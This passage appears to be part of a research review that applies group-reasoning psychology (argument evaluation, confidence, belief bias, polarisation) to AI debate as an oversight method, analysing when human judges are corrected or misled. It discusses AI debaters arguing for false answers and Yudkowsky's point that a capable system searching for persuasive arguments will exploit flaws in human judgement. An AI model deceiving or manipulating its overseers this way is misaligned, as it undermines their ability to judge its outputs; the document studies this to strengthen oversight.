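| Rejected the wrong solution | 94% | 45% |

In Geography, people accepted the wrong move more often (55%) than the correct one (36%). Suppose they had to choose between the two solutions and guessed whenever they accepted both or neither. The share who chose correctly would be the average of the share who accepted the correct solution and the share who rejected the wrong one. That average is 91% for the loop puzzle and about 40% for Geography, so a judge with no arguments to read would do worse than chance on Geography.

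Amir and colleagues predicted the difference from the mathematics of the puzzles rather than inferring demonstrability from group success. They found similar results with the easy versions, and when they repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 55 people. However, the participants never discussed anything. Amir and colleagues calculated group performance by putting the individual rates into a formula that requires a majority to accept the correct solution and reject the wrong one. Under this formula, larger groups get steadily better at the loop puzzle. On Geography, groups improve up to 12 members and then get worse, because a group of that size usually includes someone who has found the answer, and each extra member is more likely than not to reject it.

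The experiment therefore shows that demonstrability can vary independently of difficulty, but not that demonstrability is what makes real discussions succeed. There is little evidence on that second point. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, noted that few studies had observed groups directly, so it was unclear to what extent correct members demonstrate their solutions to the others.

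Geography also shows how debate might make an answer demonstrable when it wasn't before. Amir and colleagues showed people only the proposed move. Two debaters who disagree about the move could play out the rest of the game. If the move wins, the debater defending it can beat any opponent by playing perfectly, and the judge only has to see who gets stuck. Irving and colleagues' PSPACE theorem covers this kind of problem. With strong enough players, debate should therefore help judges far more on Geography, where they would score about 40% without it, than on the loop puzzle, where they would score 91%.

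### Asking teams to rate themselves

Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022), in *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams*, tried to measure all four conditions with a questionnaire. They argued that the 1986 account did not suit lasting teams whose members differ in expertise, or complicated tasks with many parts, and that researchers had no standard way to measure demonstrability. They restated each condition more broadly to fit organisations.

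*Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022) describes how the researchers built the measure. They wrote 42 statements, including one about whether members understood the group's aim in the same way. About 200 people rated how well each statement fitted the four conditions, and the researchers kept the best 12. About 200 other people then used those 12 to rate a team they had worked in.

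A questionnaire like this can help a team find out which condition it isn't meeting. It would be less reliable for a debate, because a judge fooled by the liar may sincerely report that they had enough information and followed the argument. A test like the one Amir and colleagues used, with solutions the experimenters know to be right or wrong, doesn't depend on the judge's impression.

Nathan Meikle, one of the researchers, gave Niccum an example of a successful demonstration. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the 14-person commission investigating the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, brought a clamp, a glass of ice water and some rubber from the shuttle's booster seals to a meeting. He compressed the rubber and put it in the water, and it didn't spring back. The other members didn't need Feynman's knowledge of physics to see that a cold seal could fail. Debaters who communicate only in text have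 fewer ways to demonstrate an answer. The closest equivalents are a quotation the judge can look up, a calculation the judge can repeat, and a program the judge can run.

### Four predictions about debate

Each of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions translates into a requirement on the question, the judge or the honest debater, and each requirement leads to a prediction about the correction rate.

1. **Shared system.** The question needs a standard for correctness that the judge and both debaters accept. If they can argue about what "safe" or "better" means, a debater who is losing can switch to a different standard. Judges who receive an exact standard before the debate should have a higher correction rate than judges who get the same question without one.

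2. **Enough information.** The judge needs facts that distinguish the two answers. Giving these facts to the debaters isn't enough, since a liar can misreport what the judge can't see. If experimenters remove the decisive passage from the material the judge can check but leave it with the debaters, the correction rate should fall sharply.

3. **Recognition.** The judge must be able to tell a sound solution from an unsound one, but needn't be able to produce one. Correction rates should therefore follow judges' scores on a separate test of recognising solutions more closely than their scores on solving problems. Experimenters should give the recognition test before the debates, to avoid the circularity described above.

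4. **Ability to demonstrate.** The honest debater must know why the answer is right and have room to explain it, which gets harder when the full argument would exhaust the judge's time. Assigning the correct answer to a model doesn't ensure that it knows the reason. On the same questions, honest debaters that could have found the answer unaided should correct more judges than equally fluent debaters that couldn't.

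The reward for winning motivates the honest debater to demonstrate the correct answer, but it motivates the liar just as much. Laughlin and Ellis's conditions include a member who wants to demonstrate the truth, but not an opponent who tries to prevent that demonstration.

If all four conditions are necessary, improving one should achieve little while another is unmet. More skilled debaters should help judges who can recognise a sound argument, but they may not help judges who can't, or may mislead them more effectively. Experiments that vary only the debaters' skill could therefore get opposite results with different judges and questions.

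### A research plan that one judge can assess and another can't

Suppose researchers plan to test a new way of teaching reading by comparing 30 pupils who use it with 30 who use the old one. The debaters disagree about whether the study is large enough to detect the new method's effect, and the correct answer is no.

A common rule of thumb is that a study needs about 16/*d*² pupils in each group to have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual threshold for significance. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. The honest debater argues that *d* is likely to be about 0.1, so each group needs 1,600 pupils. The other debater argues for 0.8, in which case 25 are enough.

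Any judge with a calculator can confirm both figures, but the answer depends on which effect size is realistic. Each debater can cite earlier studies and find faults in the other's. A judge who has spent years running reading trials may recognise at once that 0.8 is implausible for a method like this, while a judge from outside the field may have no way to tell, even though the question, transcript and true answer are the same. The answer could become demonstrable to the outsider too if both debaters accepted a review of earlier trials as reliable.

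It would be much harder to demonstrate which of two research plans is more valuable. The debaters and the judge would first have to agree on what makes a result valuable, and the most decisive evidence wouldn't exist until someone had carried out both plans.

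## Whether arguments or confidence change minds

When a group adopts the right answer, the member who had it may have given a convincing argument or may just have sounded sure. It is hard to tell which, because people who are right also tend to be more confident. In AI debate, both debaters can sound equally certain. So if groups succeed by deferring to their most confident member, their success is weak evidence of how well a judge would choose between two AI debaters.

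Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, ran four experiments to find out whether arguments or confidence matter more in changing minds. In the first two, people read arguments alone without discussing them, so they were closer to a debate judge's position than members of a discussion group are.

### What one printed argument can do

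The first experiment gave 42 students in Paris three short problems. The best known asks what a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. After answering each problem, the students read an argument that an earlier participant had given for one of the answers, and could then change their own answer. The arguments were printed and contained no phrases like "it's obvious" or "I guess", so readers couldn't tell how sure the other person had been.

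In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and the student switched in 18 of them (45%). In 35 cases, a student with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one, and the student never switched.

The second experiment used a different puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

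In the main version, 215 people answered the puzzle online, gave a reason, and then read one argument against their answer. In a second version, everyone read an argument for each side. In a third, the experimenters picked arguments at random from those earlier participants had written, in case the ones they had chosen before were unusually good. For this puzzle, they counted an answer as right only if the person also gave a correct reason.

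| Problem and arguments shown | Wrong at first, then switched to the right answer | Right at first, then switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball type, one opposing argument | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0 of 35 |
| Linda, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 (39%) | 0 of 19 |
| Linda, an argument for each side | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0 of 5 |
| Linda, one randomly picked opposing argument | 41 of 83 (49%) | 0 of 20 |

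The third row most resembles a debate, though neither argument replied to the other. Its correction rate is about the same as in the other rows, so showing a wrong argument beside the right one did little to stop people from correcting a wrong answer.

Most people who switched understood why. Of the 65 in the second row, 62 could explain the right answer afterwards. Another version kept the same arguments but asked whether a married person is looking at another married person, which really is impossible to tell. Only one of the 26 people who had correctly said so changed their answer, so the argument didn't persuade people by its wording alone.

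Being confident in a wrong answer didn't make readers less likely to switch either. In the main version, the more confident half switched slightly more often than the less confident half (42% against 36%, a difference that could be due to chance). People who rated their own reasons highly were more likely to switch than those who rated them poorly (46% against 30%). Trouche and colleagues suspect that the argument was simple enough for readers to understand it suddenly, before they could start thinking of counterarguments. If so, the result may not hold for arguments that take longer to follow.

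More than half of the people who started out wrong still kept their answers. Discussion may have done better because people could clear up each other's misunderstandings and answer objections, which isn't possible with a printed argument.

### When the right member isn't the most confident

In the third experiment, 98 Swiss students tried the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. In the fourth, 151 French ten- and eleven-year-olds did the same with three arithmetic problems. They had to work out how long four birds take to fly round a mountain if three birds take 30 minutes, and how many books are on a shelf if one of them is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right. In the last problem, they had to work out how much a collector makes by buying a stamp for €60, selling it for €70, buying it back for €80 and selling it again for €90.

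| Problem | Right alone | Right after discussion | Groups with a right member that adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda (students) | 22% | 63% | 11 of 11 |
| Birds (children) | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 |
| Books (children) | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 |
| Stamp (children) | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 |

The experimenters reasonably excluded one group from the 11 out of 11. One of its members had the right answer, but the group settled on another. Its members had followed the logic but then objected that someone might be widowed or in a civil union, and so neither clearly married nor unmarried. Their objection shows how a dispute about definitions can undo an otherwise conclusive argument.

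In four of the 11 student groups, the most confident member had a wrong answer, but the right answer still prevailed. On the bird and book problems, the right answer prevailed in 11 of the 12 cases where a member had it but wasn't the most confident. The samples are small, but these results are hard to explain if groups simply follow their most confident member.

Some participants could also apply what they had learned to new problems. The students later worked alone on two similar puzzles. The correct answer was "yes" to one and "impossible to tell" to the other, so a student who had only learned to say yes would get the second wrong. Of the students, 39% solved both, compared with 22% who had solved the original puzzle alone. Among children whose groups had included someone with the right answer, 63% solved a new version of the bird problem, 56% the book problem and 44% the stamp problem.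 When an experimenter had explained the solution instead, the figures were 57%, 55% and 57%, and the differences could be due to chance.

The stamp problem is the exception. Groups followed a correct member who wasn't the most confident in only four of seven cases. The collector makes €20, but many people answer €10 because paying €80 for a stamp just sold for €70 looks like a loss that cancels the first profit. Trouche and colleagues suggest that a child could reach €20 by adding and subtracting the four amounts but be unable to explain what is wrong with the other calculation. They cite an earlier finding that the share of undergraduates who answered €10 fell from 46% to 12% when the collector traded two different objects.

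A good debater could make the same change and ask the judge to imagine two stamps. On problems like this, explaining why the wrong answer looks right may be more useful than proving the right one. In double consultancy, neither side replies to the other, so debate should have its largest advantage over it when a false answer has an appealing argument with a flaw that is hard to spot.

### Evidence that people follow confidence

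Confidence played a larger role in other experiments. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, had pairs solve a range of problems, including easy mathematics. In 24 pairs the more confident member was right, and all 24 adopted that member's answer. The more confident member was wrong in another 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Some of the less confident partners may have been wrong too, and those pairs would probably have failed anyway. But in a wider analysis, Zarnoth and Sniezek found that confidence influenced pairs and larger groups more than its link with being right would explain.

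Using similar problems, Aramovich and Larson also found that confidence affected which answer people preferred, whether or not that answer was correct. Part of the reason was that people who alone had the right answer but weren't sure of it often didn't speak up. AI debate removes this obstacle because it requires someone to argue for each answer. Aramovich and Larson also found that members of a correct minority were more likely to demonstrate the solution than members of a correct majority, presumably because a majority can prevail without explaining anything. A debater facing an undecided judge is closer to the minority's position.

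Confidence is most misleading on questions that most people get wrong. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) argues that people feel sure of an answer when most of what comes to mind supports it. People with similar experience draw on similar clues, so they tend to be more confident in the popular answer, which is usually right. But most people think the capital of Australia is Sydney, so if two people disagree about whether it is Sydney or Canberra, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

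Koriat paired people who had never met and took the more confident person's answer as the pair's. In one task, people judged which of two irregular lines was longer. On items that most people got right, the better members of the pairs were right 82% of the time on average, and the more confident answers were right 85% of the time. On items that most people got wrong, the figures were 25% for the better members and 17% for the more confident answers.

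Nobody talked in that experiment, so nobody could argue for the unpopular answer. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015), 40 real pairs discussed true-or-false statements about geography, such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida". Most people think this is true because they picture South America directly below North America, but Lima is further east. On statements that most people got wrong, accuracy fell from 34% when people answered alone to 21% when they answered in pairs. On statements that most people got right, it rose from 79% to 89%.

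The harm lasted after the discussion. When participants answered the misleading questions again on their own, only 26% of their answers were right, though their average confidence had risen from 80% to 85%.

These pairs did more than defer to the surer member. When two members disagreed, the more confident one prevailed 65% of the time, and only 58% in a similar experiment with lines. Across both experiments, pairs did even worse on the misleading questions than they would have by always taking the more confident answer. So discussion itself probably made things worse, as people exchanged clues that pointed to the wrong answer. Without a map, someone who correctly believes that Lima is east of Miami has no argument comparable to the remark about Linda. Arguments did change minds in Koriat's experiments, but the more convincing ones seem to have supported the wrong answers.

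### Lucky guesses

Part of the disagreement may come from the format of the questions. Hardly anyone gets the bat-and-ball problem right (the ball costs 5 cents) by chance, but guessing on a two-option question gives the right answer half the time. Someone who guessed correctly can't demonstrate the answer and probably isn't confident of it.

Suppose 20% of people understand a two-option problem and the rest guess. Then 60% are right, but two-thirds of those are guessers. Now put people in pairs and consider the pairs that disagree. In a third of them, the right member understands the problem. In the other two-thirds, both members guessed. If those who understand always persuade their partners and pairs of guessers settle the matter by chance, the right answer prevails in

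1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 67%

of disagreements. An experimenter might conclude that good arguments often fail, when in fact everybody who had one succeeded. If the surer guesser tends to prevail, confidence will also seem to matter more than being right.

Aramovich and Larson recognised this problem and suggested letting people write their own answers. Trouche and colleagues did so in their first experiment and checked people's reasons in the others. These methods better test whether arguments persuade, but they also make Trouche and colleagues' loss rate of zero less surprising. On the Linda puzzle, everyone they counted as right had already explained the answer correctly.

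Debate judges usually choose between two options, and many of those who start out right will have guessed. Those who guessed have no reason of their own to set against a false argument, so their loss rate should be higher than in the table above. The correction rate is also harder to interpret with two options, because judges who switch answers 45% of the time whatever they read will have a correction rate and a loss rate of 45%. A high correction rate on these questions is good evidence that judges are following the truth only if the loss rate is much lower.

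### Lazy speakers and careful listeners

Hugo Mercier, a co-author of the 2014 experiments, and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber have a theory that explains why people who reason badly alone can still recognise a good argument. Its main claim is that reasoning serves mainly to exchange arguments with other people (Mercier, *The Argumentative Theory*, 2016). If Martin tells Sarah to take a different subway line, she may not trust his judgement, but if he adds that her usual line wasn't running this morning, she has a reason to change her plans without having to trust it.

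The theory predicts that people produce arguments and evaluate them in different ways. Speakers want to convince, so they look for points on their own side. They start with a fairly weak argument and improve it only if someone objects. This saves effort, because it is hard to guess which of many possible objections the other person will raise. Listeners have more to lose from a bad argument, so they should demand good reasons, but also accept a strong argument for a conclusion they dislike.

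Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by tricking people into judging their own arguments. Participants solved five logic problems online and explained their answers. They then saw each problem again with an answer and argument supposedly from someone else. For one problem, the experimenters misreported the participant's original answer and presented the real answer and argument as another person's.

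People who didn't notice the trick rejected their own arguments 56% of the time in one experiment and 58% in another. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often (66% and 69%) than their arguments for right ones (41% and 43%). While writing their arguments in the second experiment, however, the same people had abandoned right first answers about as often as wrong ones.

About half of the participants noticed the trick, and the experimenters left them out of the main analysis. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the study, points out that those who noticed had tended to do well on the problems. The rest may not have been paying much attention. Inattention wouldn't explain why they rejected more bad arguments than good ones, but it would make them an unrepresentative sample for estimating how well people evaluate arguments.

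Participants also fell well short of evaluating arguments carefully. They accepted 34% and 31% of their own arguments for wrong answers, even though the experimenters had told them that they had originally given the right one. This probably exaggerates the usual loss rate, because they had found the same arguments convincing a few minutes earlier.

Koriat raises a broader objection, citing earlier work which held that finding a correct answer takes nearly the same skills as recognising one. If so, people who produce bad arguments will also be bad at judging them. People who had failed to solve Amir and colleagues' puzzles could usually recognise a correct loop but not a winning move in the game Geography, which suggests that the objection applies to only some problems. So the theory's claim about careful listeners probably holds only for problems where they have a way to check the answer.

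Listeners may also put less effort into understanding an argument if they distrust the speaker. Mercier and Sperber (2019) accept that trust affects this effort, but they argue that, for a given amount of effort, listeners should reach the same verdict whoever is speaking, just as a proof is equally good if it comes from a scoundrel. Mercier and two colleagues tested highly trusted and highly distrusted sources and found no effect on how people rated the arguments. This is encouraging for debate, where the judge knows that one side may be lying, provided the judge still makes the effort to understand the arguments.

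The theory gives less reason to expect that debate will help spectators. Mercier expects reasoning to work best when people who disagree can respond to each other. A strong argument can change the mind of someone who only reads it, but a weaker one may prompt counterarguments that nobody answers, leaving the reader more convinced of their original view. Mercier and Landemore (2012), in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, say a reader deliberates only by genuinely weighing arguments for both sides. A judge who only thinks up rebuttals to the debaters' points isn't doing that. If this is right, debaters should correct more judges when they address the judges' likely objections, and letting judges state their objections should help further.

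### Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo

Richard Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, used Mercier and Sperber's theory to argue for AI debate. He said that human reasoning evolved largely to win arguments, which explains faults such as overconfidence. But people have still used it to do science, so debate might also lead towards the truth even if its incentives aren't quite right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of advanced AI, made two objections in the comments. The first was that a mutation letting one person appreciate a new and more sophisticated kind of argument wouldn't help that person win arguments, because nobody else would find that kind convincing yet. The mutation must have spread because it was useful in some other way, such as understanding the world. The second was that if arguments did nothing except persuade people, there would be no reason for persuasive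 arguments to help anyone build a spaceship.

Ngo replied that he had summarised the theory badly. In Mercier and Sperber's account, listeners try to tell better arguments from worse ones, so persuasion depends partly on being right. This answers the spaceship point, though it doesn't fully explain how the first careful listeners benefited. How well people evaluate arguments now matters more for a debate judge than how they came to do so.

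Yudkowsky's other, more serious objection is that people can recognise good arguments only until the search for arguments they rate highly becomes too intense. Human judgement developed among human persuaders, he argued, and a much more capable system that searches for whatever people rate highly will eventually find things they rate highly for the wrong reasons. He compared this to an early search engine that ranks recipe pages by how often they contain the word "omelet", which works until advertisers start filling their pages with the word.

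A simple model shows the effect. Suppose an argument's persuasiveness, *U*, is its real quality, *V*, plus an error, *D*. Both *V* and *D* are normally distributed around zero and independent of each other. For an argument with persuasiveness *u*, the expected quality is

*u* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*D*)),

where var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. If both variances are 1, an argument with a persuasiveness of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the variance of the error is 10, an argument with a persuasiveness of 11 has an expected quality of only 1. It is still better than average, but most of its appeal is error. Yudkowsky expects real cases to be worse than this, because a wider search is more likely to reach areas where human judgement is especially unreliable.

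Yudkowsky's example has a single AI system with no opponent, so it is closer to consultancy than to debate. An honest debater can search just as hard for the flaw in a misleading argument, and the judge may only need to recognise that flaw when the debater points it out. Ngo accepted Yudkowsky's argument and gave it as one reason to want debate, which he hoped would let people evaluate more complex arguments than they could alone. He agreed that debate would eventually fail, but hoped it would first help researchers find a better way to align AI. He said he had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified.

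The experiments with printed arguments can't settle this, because the wrong arguments in them came from sincere students and other volunteers, who had no skill in defending false answers. A typical wrong argument was that the bat costs $1, so the ball must cost 10 cents. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents has probably already considered and rejected it. A skilled advocate would look for an argument that the judge hadn't considered.

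### What the two rates mean for a judge's accuracy

Recall that if a share *a* of judges start out right, with a loss rate of *l* and a correction rate of *c*, their final accuracy is

*a*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

If 30% of judges start out right, and judges respond to a debate as the Paris students did to printed arguments, 45% of those who start out wrong would switch to the right answer and none of the others would switch away from it. Accuracy would rise from 30% to 61.5% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.45).

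Now suppose 80% of judges start out right on an easier set of questions. The correction rate is still 45%, but a more skilful false advocate produces a loss rate of 15%. Final accuracy is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 77%, slightly below the 80% from direct answering. Judges who start out wrong are three times as likely to switch as those who start out right, but the debate still misleads 12 judges in every 100 and corrects only nine.

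The gains and losses cancel out when

*a* = *c* / (*c* + *l*).

If debate leads 45% of initially wrong judges to the right answer and 15% of initially right judges to the wrong one, it raises overall accuracy when fewer than 75% of judges start out right and lowers it when more than 75% do.

The 15% is only an illustration. In the table of printed arguments, 145 of 339 wrong answers (43%) changed to right ones, and none of 79 right answers changed. With only 79 right answers, the true loss rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. At that rate, debate would break even when about 91% of judges start with the right answer, so it would help nearly any group of judges who face arguments of that kind.

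Koriat's geography questions give a different result. Accuracy on the misleading ones fell from 34% before the discussion to 26% when people answered alone again afterward. Because about twice as many answers were wrong as right at the start, the loss rate must have been at least about 1.9 times the correction rate. Hearing arguments therefore doesn't always help judges who start out mostly wrong, but it does help if the right answer has an argument they can check, as in the Linda puzzle.

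Carro and colleagues' human judges fall in between. If their correction rate was 45%, like the Paris students', their loss rate must have been about 24%. Some of the judges who gave up right answers could have been guessing, while others could have understood the problem until the debater defending the wrong answer talked them out of it. Experimenters could tell the two groups apart by asking judges for their reasons before the debate. They could also give judges a similar problem afterwards, without debaters. Judges who switched because they understood the argument should often solve it, as many of the students and children did, while judges who gave in to a confident debater should do no better than before.

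## Syllogisms, prior beliefs and contested claims

People often come to an argument about vaccines or abortion with a view they would like to keep, whereas they don't much care whether a ball costs 5 cents or 10. Logic problems are a good way to measure how much this matters. An argument's logical validity depends only on its form, so experimenters can keep the form and change the subject.

### Three syllogisms

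A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion would have to be true whenever both premises were true. For example:

*All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins can fly.*

This is valid, although penguins can't fly. The mistake is in the first premise, not in the reasoning.

Belief bias makes people reject the penguin argument, because they don't believe its conclusion, and accept this one:

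*Everything made of gold is expensive. Some wedding rings are expensive. So some wedding rings are made of gold.*

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. Some hotels are expensive too, and no hotel is made of gold.

Myside bias is the tendency to accept arguments for conclusions one supports:

*Every just law protects the vulnerable. Laws against abortion protect the vulnerable. So laws against abortion are just.*

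The first premise leaves open whether some unjust laws also protect the vulnerable, so this argument is invalid in the same way as the one about gold. Opponents of abortion are more likely to miss the mistake, while supporters of abortion rights are more likely to miss it in a matching argument that laws permitting abortion are just because they protect personal freedom. Massolo and Traversi distinguish the two biases by whether evidence could settle the belief. For example, a jeweller's test could settle a belief about a ring, but no test shows whether a law is just.

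Syllogisms are intellective tasks whatever their subject, so one member with the right answer should be enough to persuade a group. If prior beliefs interfere, persuading the group should take more members with the right answer.

### Groups got better at accepting arguments, not at rejecting them

Massolo and Traversi gave eight syllogisms about everyday facts to 115 psychology students in Argentina. Four of the syllogisms were valid and four were invalid, and two of each had a believable conclusion. The students read an explanation of validity and answered alone. They then discussed the arguments in groups of four or five until they agreed, and answered alone again. Another 111 students did the same with arguments about abortion, mostly in groups of four or five. For these arguments, a conclusion counted as believable if it matched the student's own position.

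Accuracy rose from 71% alone to 78% in groups on the factual arguments, and from 67% to 77% on abortion. The averages hide large differences between kinds of argument:

| Argument | Facts, alone | Facts, in groups | Abortion, alone | Abortion, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 83% | 98% | 66% | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 63% | 88% | 65% | 75% |
| Invalid, believable | 51% | 44% | 62% | 75% |
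| Invalid, unbelievable | 88% | 83% | 77% | 65% |

Nearly all the improvement came from valid arguments. On invalid ones, average accuracy fell from about 70% to 64% in the first study and stayed at about 70% in the second. Groups were more willing to call any argument valid. They accepted 65% of factual arguments, compared with 52% for students working alone, and 57% of arguments about abortion, compared with 48%. This willingness alone would have lowered accuracy on invalid arguments as much as it raised accuracy on valid ones. Overall accuracy rose, so groups also got somewhat better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, but by less than the figures for valid arguments suggest.

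This is a discouraging result for debate, where a judge has to reject a bad argument about as often as accept a good one. Validity may be easier to demonstrate than invalidity. A student can show that an argument is valid by working through it step by step, but showing that one is invalid takes a counterexample, such as the golden hotel, and people seldom look for one when the conclusion seems true. Massolo and Traversi offer a similar explanation for the factual arguments. They suggest that larger groups made more attempts to support the believable conclusions because everyone in a group found the same ones believable.

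They suggest that groups did better on invalid believable arguments about abortion because some members disliked the conclusion and looked for a flaw. This can explain only part of the result, since 92% of the students supported abortion rights and 17 of the 25 groups had no member who opposed abortion. When students answered these questions alone again, accuracy fell from 75% to 65%, close to where it had started. Many students had probably gone along with their group without being convinced.

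The second study is also a poor example of myside bias, because students working alone accepted 52% of the arguments for their own side and 44% of those for the other side. Belief affected their judgments of the factual arguments much more. They accepted 66% of those with believable conclusions and 38% of the rest. Discussion reduced both gaps by only about four points.

### How many correct members did a group need?

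Massolo and Traversi conclude that the "truth wins" model best describes the groups on factual arguments and the majority rule model on abortion. Both conclusions look doubtful.

In the first study, truth wins matched 79% of the 192 group decisions, truth-supported wins matched 77%, and majority rule matched 69%. The first two rules differ only for groups with a single correct member. Those groups succeeded just 27% of the time, so truth-supported wins should fit better overall, although its figure here is lower.

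The published percentages are consistent with 11 such decisions, three of them right. They also suggest that Massolo and Traversi didn't count the other eight, which truth-supported wins predicts would fail, as correct predictions. Counting them would raise its fit to 156 of 192 decisions, or 81%. Three-quarters of the failures involved an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, where one would expect belief to make a correct answer hard to defend.

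In the second study, majority rule matched 48% of the groups' correct answers and truth wins matched 21%. These percentages cover only correct answers, so they aren't comparable with the figures from the first study. The 21% is puzzling because 148 of the 153 correct answers came from groups with at least one correct member, and all 148 are consistent with truth wins. Massolo and Traversi must have counted more narrowly here, perhaps including only groups in which the correct members were a minority.

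The most useful comparison is again between groups with one correct member. These groups reached the right answer in seven of 17 cases on abortion (41%), compared with 27% on factual arguments. The sample is too small to show that abortion was easier, but there is no sign that a lone correct member did worse on the more divisive subject. These groups are also a harsh test of truth wins, because some of the lone correct members would have been guessing.

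### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

A group whose members already agree may not correct anyone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that such groups usually hold a more extreme version of their original view after discussing it, which he called the law of group polarisation. For example, moderately feminist women become more strongly feminist after talking to each other.

*Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within* (Landemore and Mercier, 2012) describes Sunstein's two explanations. People want the group's approval, so they move towards what seems to be its norm. They also hear more arguments for one side than the other. Suppose five people each know two arguments for a proposal and one against, all different. Once they have shared them, each person knows ten arguments for and five against, so the margin in favour has grown from one to five. They now have reason to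 feel surer than before, although nobody has given in to pressure, and the group may be right.

Landemore and Mercier add a third cause, confirmation bias, the tendency to look for reasons to believe what one already thinks. This bias is useful when people disagree, because each side finds the best case for its own view and everyone hears both. When people agree, they all look for reasons to support the same view, and giving them more information may not help.

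They therefore see polarisation as a problem with discussions in which nobody weighs opposing arguments, and they don't count such discussions as deliberation. This defence is a little too easy, because on that definition no polarised discussion could count as evidence against deliberation. Sunstein himself considered the objection that such discussions aren't deliberation, and replied that even like-minded people have different perspectives to exchange. On this explanation, AI debate removes both of Sunstein's causes, because each answer has an advocate and a single judge has no group to please, but it doesn't remove the judge's own confirmation bias.

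In 2000, a citizens' jury in Australia considered a controversial road through a rainforest. The political theorists Goodin and Niemeyer found that jurors' attitudes changed mostly while they visited the site and heard witnesses, before the formal discussion. Three-quarters of the jurors rated discussion as the least important reason for their change of mind. Landemore and Mercier object that the jurors had also questioned the witnesses and talked among themselves over lunch. The case is therefore weak evidence that silent reflection changed their minds, but a debate judge who can question the debaters is in a similar position to those jurors.

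### Two tests with human judges

If prior beliefs weaken debate, judges whose general outlook favours the false answer should have a lower correction rate than other judges. Confident judges should also be harder to correct than unsure ones. Two experiments recorded enough about their judges to check this.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. From a survey of 650 Americans, they chose as judges 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges said whether a claim was true and how sure they were, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. They could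 ask questions but couldn't open the web pages the AI quoted.

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people would have weaker beliefs. They first asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The debate was about a more specific question. One debater might argue that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other would argue that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will find the second answer more plausible. Each debater wrote three short statements, and each participant judged only one debate or consultancy.

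The published figures from both experiments are detailed enough to work out correction and loss rates:

| Judges | Debate: corrected | Debate: lost | Consultancy: corrected | Consultancy: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, mainstream views | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) |
| Rahman, sceptics | 38 of 82 (46%) | 23 of 134 (17%) | 44 of 90 (49%) | 33 of 131 (25%) |
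| Carro, right general belief | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 29 (7%) | 10 of 19 (53%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| Carro, wrong general belief | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

Contrary to the first prediction, judges with the less accurate outlook corrected their wrong answers in debate at least as often as the others did. Accuracy rose from 62% to 69% among the COVID-19 sceptics and from 64% to 71% among judges with mainstream views. The paper's summary shows a much larger gap between the groups, 4.7% for sceptics and 15.2% for the mainstream group, because it reports debate's lead over consultancy. Those figures differ mainly because consultancy reduced the accuracy of judges with mainstream views so much.

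The COVID-19 experiment is a weaker test than it seems, however, because the two groups were about equally accurate before the debates. A judge's general outlook therefore had little to do with which specific claims they got wrong. For example, someone who trusts masks can still be unsure how well cloth ones work. General beliefs mattered much more in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where 62% of judges with the right general belief started with the right specific answer, compared with 20% of the others. Debate still corrected the two groups at similar rates, but so many judges with the wrong general belief started with the wrong answer that only 44% of that group ended up right. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics, so their result may not extend to beliefs that people are attached to.

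In the COVID-19 debates, judges who had been less confident in a wrong answer were more likely to correct it. The correction rate was 62% for those who had been less than 40% sure, 50% for those in the middle, and 33% for those who had been more than 70% sure. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges improved more, but only by four or five points, which could be chance. Trouche and colleagues found no such effect with the Linda puzzle, probably because the argument about Linda is conclusive and anyone can check it. A judge who can't check an argument about masks has to weigh it against what they already believe, so the strength of that belief matters.

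### What an opponent adds

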